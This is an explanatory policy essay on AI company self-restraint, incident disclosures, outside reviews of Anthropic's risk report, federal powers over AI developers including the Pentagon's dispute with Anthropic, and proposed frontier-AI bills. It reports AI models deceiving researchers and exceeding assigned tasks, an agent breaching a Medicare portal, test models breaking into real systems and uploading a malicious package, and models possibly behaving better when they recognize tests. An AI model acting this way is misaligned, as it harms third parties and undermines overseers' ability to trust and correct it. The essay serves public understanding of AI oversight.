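OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

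People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. That was its main selling point, but it also made the test results more worrying, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do more harm if nobody is watching each step. OpenAI gave up a better product for safety reasons, although no law required it to and no official had told it to.

OpenAI's sacrifice was limited because it still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the passing standard and ran the tests itself. Outsiders know that one model failed, but they can't easily tell how close the models that passed came to failing.

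### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

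Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic made the announcement less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so it was telling new shareholders that it would move more slowly than it could.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is probably so low because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

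Still, the number of days a delay postpones dangerous capabilities is a poor measure of its value. Six weeks of security work that prevents a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model's weights would justify the delay even if those capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about 37 days. The delay exceeds 14 days because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is still small because researchers can carry on with the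 previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismissed the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough.

Outsiders have no easy way to check whether the November delay was real. One commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could settle the matter with records of how it used its computers, but it has not published any.

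Companies have slowed down before, usually after something went wrong. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman says the breach of Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic also slowed part of its training after its own incidents. Yet on November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

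### What companies disclose about incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publishing embarrassing failures helps other developers look for the same faults. But the count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to report.

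Late notice can also harm the victims of an incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had exposed patients' records, officials couldn't have warned those patients for about three months.

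Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company was testing Claude models' hacking skills and had told the models they were in a simulation. A misconfiguration gave them internet access, and they broke into real systems. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

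Anthropic partly blamed the misconfiguration, but it also judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. This account is fairly candid, since a company could more comfortably have blamed only the test setup.

In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic attributed the break-ins to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to Calvin's criticism, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei has since accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. The explanation matters because it determines what Anthropic had to fix. If the misconfiguration was the whole problem, Anthropic needed only to disconnect its tests from the internet. If the models were reckless, it also had to change how it trains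 them, and customers already using similar models had reason to worry.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has checked some of Anthropic's self-assessments. In the most recent of these, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", so it does sometimes give itself a worse rating.

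Anthropic argues for "low" on the grounds that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can keep hidden, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. One weakness it admits is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

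METR published its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could judge its reasoning but not examine the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

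The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement much less reassuring, because limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review.

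Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR had much better access for its November review, including extensive non-public data. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but adds that those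 models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Because METR had better access, it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible concern, especially if the developers are in China. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgment because they can't see most of the best evidence.

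Anthropic's conclusions in August were therefore plausible, but the company had not proved them, and self-interest is only one possible reason why. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. A government agency would face the same scientific problem, though it wouldn't have a product to sell.

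### Past restraint as a guide to the future

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will sometimes give up revenue or time for safety without being ordered to. Amodei argues that the sacrifices Anthropic made over the past year, including by refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Department of War, far outweigh the failings on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were free to choose.

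None of the sacrifices in this record threatened a company's survival or clearly put a rival ahead. OpenAI replaced its shelved model within two months, and Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait were short. These cases don't show what either company would do if safety required it to stay a year behind its rivals. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, using methods that METR doubts would detect a higher risk.

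The record is also selective. Companies announce the models they hold back, but if they release a model they should have held back, it looks like any other product until it causes harm. The evidence also comes mostly from two companies, so it reveals little about how Google, Meta or xAI would behave.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But Adler wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nothing now requires OpenAI to shelve the next model that fails its tests, and Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it considers the experiment over.

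## What the government can compel, now and under proposed laws

Federal officials who can't persuade an AI company to cooperate have three main powers over it. The president can direct production and demand information under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict who receives a model, and the Department of War can exclude a company from its contracts as a supply chain risk. Congress wrote none of the laws behind these powers for frontier models. The powers can hurt a company badly, but they don't give any agency a general right to test a model before release or to keep a dangerous one off the market.

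### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get steel and other supplies ahead of civilian buyers. Its main power lets the president make a company fill an order before anyone else's, if the president finds that the order is needed for the national defense. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting power grids and preparing for emergencies. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid-19 patients. A separate provision lets the president demand information from companies.

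A priority order might require an AI developer to run the government's work on its computers before its other customers' work. It's much less clear whether the act could make the developer build something it doesn't sell, such as a version of its model without safeguards. The developer could argue that the act governs the order in which it fills contracts and gives officials no say over what it designs. Officials could answer that the model already exists and that they are only lifting a restriction on its use. No court has settled the question.

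Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be too small to matter much to a large developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The government has used the act to regulate AI developers once, and only to get information. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report on their "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks,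 and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting those abilities.

The duty to report applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, pending better criteria from the Commerce Department. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous without being large. Developers had to describe their training plans, say how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests, but they didn't have to pass those tests or get permission before releasing a model.

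In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report quarterly under the 2023 order. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A later president could restore the requirement just as quickly, but a company might challenge it in court. Nobody had tested it there before the revocation. The 2023 order was narrower than a licensing system but stronger in one respect than Trump's June 2026 order, because companies had to comply.

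### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license for exports that might harm national security or foreign policy. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the license requirement on one company by letter, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation.

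Companies have few ways to fight an export control decision. Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. This makes export controls more convenient than the Defense Production Act for officials who want to act within days.

But the law governs who receives a technology. It doesn't let officials tell a company how to train a model, and a company could in principle keep using a controlled model itself and serving American citizens. Information that is already public is generally exempt, so the controls do little to restrict an open-weight model once its files are online. A dispute is also likely over models that customers use through the internet, because the Commerce Department has traditionally treated online access to software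 as a service, which is not an export if the customer never receives the software itself.

In January 2025, under Biden, the department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went much further because they also cut off the American public. The rule on foreign nationals may explain why a law about exports affected Americans. A company with millions of customers can't easily check everyone's citizenship, so shutting the service down may be the only quick way to comply.

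### Supply chain risk designations

A supply chain risk designation takes away a company's customers without ordering the company to do anything. The company may then give in to the government's demands to get them back.

Two laws allow the Department of War to exclude a supplier in this way, and the difference between them later mattered in court. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert the department's sensitive systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or manipulate how it works. Under the second law, officials must normally notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond, and they must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They can postpone the notice in urgent cases.

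According to MeriTalk, the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, but an aircraft maker could still use Claude for its advertising. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label publicly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes the label as usually reserved for companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries.

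### Anthropic's contract and the department's demand

The Department of War began using Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the later opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to that opinion, Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

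In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept that language. The department threatened to cancel the contract, designate the company a supply chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to get the model without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26 and said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. That is a good objection to the department's reasoning, but the threats weren't legally incompatible. Officials could value a product and still distrust the company that controls it.

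The department never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. In the announcement, Hegseth told military suppliers to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which is more than the designation can require. He signed a formal determination on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended in early September.

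### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said it shared Anthropic's concerns and that the contract protected against both uses.

The contract language OpenAI published restricts the model's use mostly by referring to existing rules. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department loosened its policy, this clause on its own would restrict less. Existing policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department decides what is appropriate.

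OpenAI also relied on technical control, keeping the model on cloud servers, retaining its own safeguards and arranging for its engineers to stay involved. After criticism, it added a term that barred the department from intentionally using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department thus accepted in writing something close to one of Anthropic's two conditions, which suggests that it objected at least partly to how Anthropic negotiated or to letting the company decide what the limits meant. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for disagreement if an agency collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners.

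### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the department had used both laws. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The department could still buy AI from other companies.

In August the same court ruled for Anthropic again, this time after considering the full case. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's criticism of the department's views on how to use AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

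The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the 2018 law, however, declined on April 8 to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 a panel ruled two to one for the department.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing national security work that the department considered authorized by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

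The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings don't formally contradict each other. One law requires an "adversary", which is a hard label to apply to an American company that wants to keep selling to the military. The other covers "any person", and a company that trains its model to refuse certain orders could be said to manipulate how the product works. But the courts do seem to have disagreed about the facts, since one saw no meaningful threat from Claude and the other found ample support for the department's fears.

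Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objects that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

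The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are not many, but Henderson's dissent also helps Anthropic. A Republican president appointed her, so the court can't easily dismiss the disagreement as partisan.

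At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, and the department could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled much of the dispute, had insisted after a California ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

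The government's behavior has been less consistent than its legal position. The NSA, which is part of the department, has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, which makes it harder to believe that every use of Anthropic's products endangered the country. The department's fears may still have been sincere, because an experiment is easier to abandon than a model that thousands of staff depend on.

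### Who may limit lawful military use

Both sides accept that the military must obey the law. They disagree about whether a supplier may forbid something that the law allows.

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, and Congress controls the military's budget, but Amodei is not an elected official. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". The department has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes Anthropic refused. On this view, the principle matters more than the specific restrictions, because a department that accepts two limits from a private company today may have to negotiate a third during a war.

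A more practical argument is that AI models differ from older weapons. A company can't change how a missile behaves after delivery, but an AI developer keeps training new versions of its model, and outsiders can't easily tell what a model will refuse to do until it refuses. Commanders who plan an operation around Claude therefore depend on decisions at Anthropic that they can't see. This concern persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority, and a promise in a contract doesn't fully answer it. However, the court was concerned with what Anthropic might do in future, and an openly declared restriction is a poor means of sabotage because the customer knows about it before buying.

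Anthropic argues that it is a seller, and that customers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. This argument is more convincing because the department could turn to OpenAI and xAI. But those alternatives also weaken Anthropic's position, because when only one company restricts a use, the department can get a model for that use from another supplier.

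Amodei gives a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, Amodei argues that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would include doing so. On autonomous weapons, Amodei objects that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. The people who built the models are in a good position to make that claim.

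The strongest part of the government's case is therefore its right to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never denied. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use on defense contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that, if the decision stands, companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. That warning seems right, because many AI companies have usage policies, and under the majority's reading it seems the department could designate any of them after a failed negotiation. Polls taken in February and March 2026 found more support for letting companies set limits than for giving the military full access.

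### State laws on frontier models

States have gone further than Congress in imposing safety duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier model bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The California and New York laws don't require companies to get permission before releasing a model, and state officials don't have access to the classified knowledge that federal testers use. On the first day of their new legislative session in December, California lawmakers introduced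 bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)). The federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI out of concern that overregulation would slow development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### The proposals before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would replace these improvised powers with ones designed for frontier models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to CAISI and undergo a form of outside audit. CAISI's director would license the auditors,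 which the draft calls "independent verification organizations".

The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the licensed auditors and would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. The orders could cover models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. That matters because a model can help build its successors, or break into somebody's systems during a test, before any customer has used it. The July bill would block fewer state laws than the June draft,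 mainly new ones on transparency, audits and incident reports.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Trahan may have lost a Republican partner by dropping the limits on state laws, though she and Obernolte are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies and compared inaction on AI to Congress's failure to regulate social media. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

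Anthropic had circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The table below compares it with the other three. The entries for those three come mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and those for Anthropic's bill come from reporting by The Next Web. A dash means these sources describe no specific provision.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | On what proof | Liability | Effect on state law |
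|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised November) | Independent verification organizations | The government, through a regulator in the Commerce Department | That the model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | None needed to stop a release, since the developer must obtain approval first | — | Stronger state laws survive |
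| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, plus civil penalties | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no license | The government, but only through a court | That there is an imminent catastrophic risk | — | Overrides some state laws |

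The columns on blocking and proof matter most, because the evidence about a new model is usually uncertain. Suppose testers think a model could probably break into hospital networks by itself, but two of their five tests point the other way. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait until the regulator was satisfied. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary stop the release on the basis of official judgment. Anthropic's bill would require officials to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. They could hardly do that with mixed results and no attack under way, so the release would go ahead.

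Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is plausible if courts took the new procedure as a reason to bar officials from using older powers such as export controls. But a company can have legitimate reasons for wanting a judge involved, and Anthropic had more reason than most after the events of that spring. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

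Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional proposals. It would have models tested before companies deploy them, even internally, and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the development work. CAISI could use this power to forbid fully automated AI research. No existing power goes nearly that far. The liability rule is also a new kind of measure, because a company could owe damages if its agent broke into someone's system, even if nobody at the company intended it.

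The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, by which time developers would probably have released several more generations of models. The plan to embed government evaluators also depends on the government finding enough of them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises both strong oversight and due process for companies, and the details of that process will determine how usable the emergency power is.

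The MONITOR Act would change the least in practice if the Trump administration already runs an informal licensing system, as Hashim and colleagues believe. Its advantage would be to give companies written rules.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed before the new Congress begins on January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the three proposals because nearly all of their sponsors are Democrats. Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

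The White House has continued to act without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so if a developer missed the deadline, the government would again have to look for an older legal power that might apply, as it did with Anthropic.

### Amodei's November plan

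Six weeks after Politico published Anthropic's bill, Amodei proposed considerably stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their offices. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model much stronger than their last one to help build the next.

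The power to block training is the biggest change from the October bill. If the government blocks only the release, the finished model stays on the company's computers, where a spy could steal it or an AI agent could misbehave. Stopping the training run prevents the model from being built. But officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts and tests of its predecessors. If they had to prove an imminent catastrophe, they could almost never stop a training run, so the plan needs a lower standard of proof than the one in Anthropic's bill.

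The waiting period would be mandatory, last longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day experiment, and also apply to its competitors. That would remove the main disadvantage of waiting alone, which is that rivals catch up. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, so the rule would give some time for testing and security work but wouldn't change the general direction of AI development. It also wouldn't slow Chinese developers.

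Some critics think the plan is too weak, and others think it serves Anthropic's interests. Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Whatever Amodei's motives, the plan would give officials authority over Anthropic that they currently lack.

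## The case for government leadership

The argument for giving officials more authority over AI companies has five premises. When someone misuses a model, most of the harm falls on outsiders, so companies spend too little on preventing it. Only the state has detailed intelligence about foreign adversaries. Only the state may lawfully compel, punish and retaliate. A company can't safely slow down unless its competitors do too. Voters can remove officials but not executives.

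People who accept all of this can still disagree widely about what the government should do. The most modest view is that a regulator should set safety standards and check that companies meet them. A stronger view is that an agency should also be able to block a dangerous model, and the strongest is that the state should build the most advanced AI itself.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early case for a regulator and, if the risks grew, for licensing. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that models can develop dangerous abilities without warning, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread quickly. In February 2023, for instance, Meta offered the files of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had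 posted the files on several websites. The contributors called self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably not be enough without government intervention.

### Most of the harm falls on outsiders

In economics, an externality is a cost, such as pollution, that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Anderljung and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that without guardrails the pursuit of innovation could impose excessive costs on society.

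An invented example shows how this affects a company's spending. A company sells a model that finds software flaws. With its current customer checks, there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will use the model this year to shut down a group of hospitals, causing $2 billion of harm. The company would bear $100 million of that in lost sales and legal costs. Better checks would cost $40 million and reduce the chance to 4 percent.

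| | Company alone | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Expected loss with present checks (10%) | $10 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss with better checks (4%) | $4 million | $80 million |
| Benefit of better checks | $6 million | $120 million |
| Cost of better checks | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net result | $34 million worse off | $80 million better off |

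The managers could turn the better checks down without being reckless if they counted only the company's own costs. The checks would pay for themselves only if the company expected to bear at least a third of the harm, or about $667 million.

Some companies might expect a notorious attack to hurt them, since customers could leave and Congress could respond with harsh new rules. But this would happen only if somebody traced the attack to the company's model, and the attackers would try to hide that link. Companies have more reason to prevent theft than misuse, because a company whose model is stolen loses its most valuable property.

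David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks product liability lawsuits should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Constantin notes that Europe has already chosen this route and that its strict rules start on December 9. In the example, a company that had to pay for all $2 billion of harm would buy the better checks without a regulator requiring it.

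Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $5 trillion pandemic by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to society. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so the safeguard is worth only $500 million to the company, half of what it costs. Victims would also have to prove which model the attackers used and that the developer had been careless.

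Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to existing liability rules, and doesn't think complying with an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough on its own. Sacks's proposal isn't purely industry-led, since courts would decide how much companies owe for their failures and force them to pay.

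### Intelligence about adversaries

An AI company can see that an account is sending its model suspicious requests, but usually not who employs the person behind the account or what a foreign army plans to do with the answers. Intelligence agencies can sometimes find out by intercepting messages, which would be a crime for a company.

Intelligence gathering is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls for governments to watch rival states' AI projects and to know where the most advanced AI chips are, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't get them. Chipmakers could help by building location features into their products, but someone still has to notice a smuggling network and persuade a foreign government to shut it down.

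The word "only" makes this premise too strong, because companies also learn a lot about adversaries. Anthropic discovered on its own that Russian spies were using Claude. On some questions, companies know far more than the government does. In 2024, current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about their models' abilities and safeguards, and only weak obligations to share it with governments (Daring Fireball, *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024).

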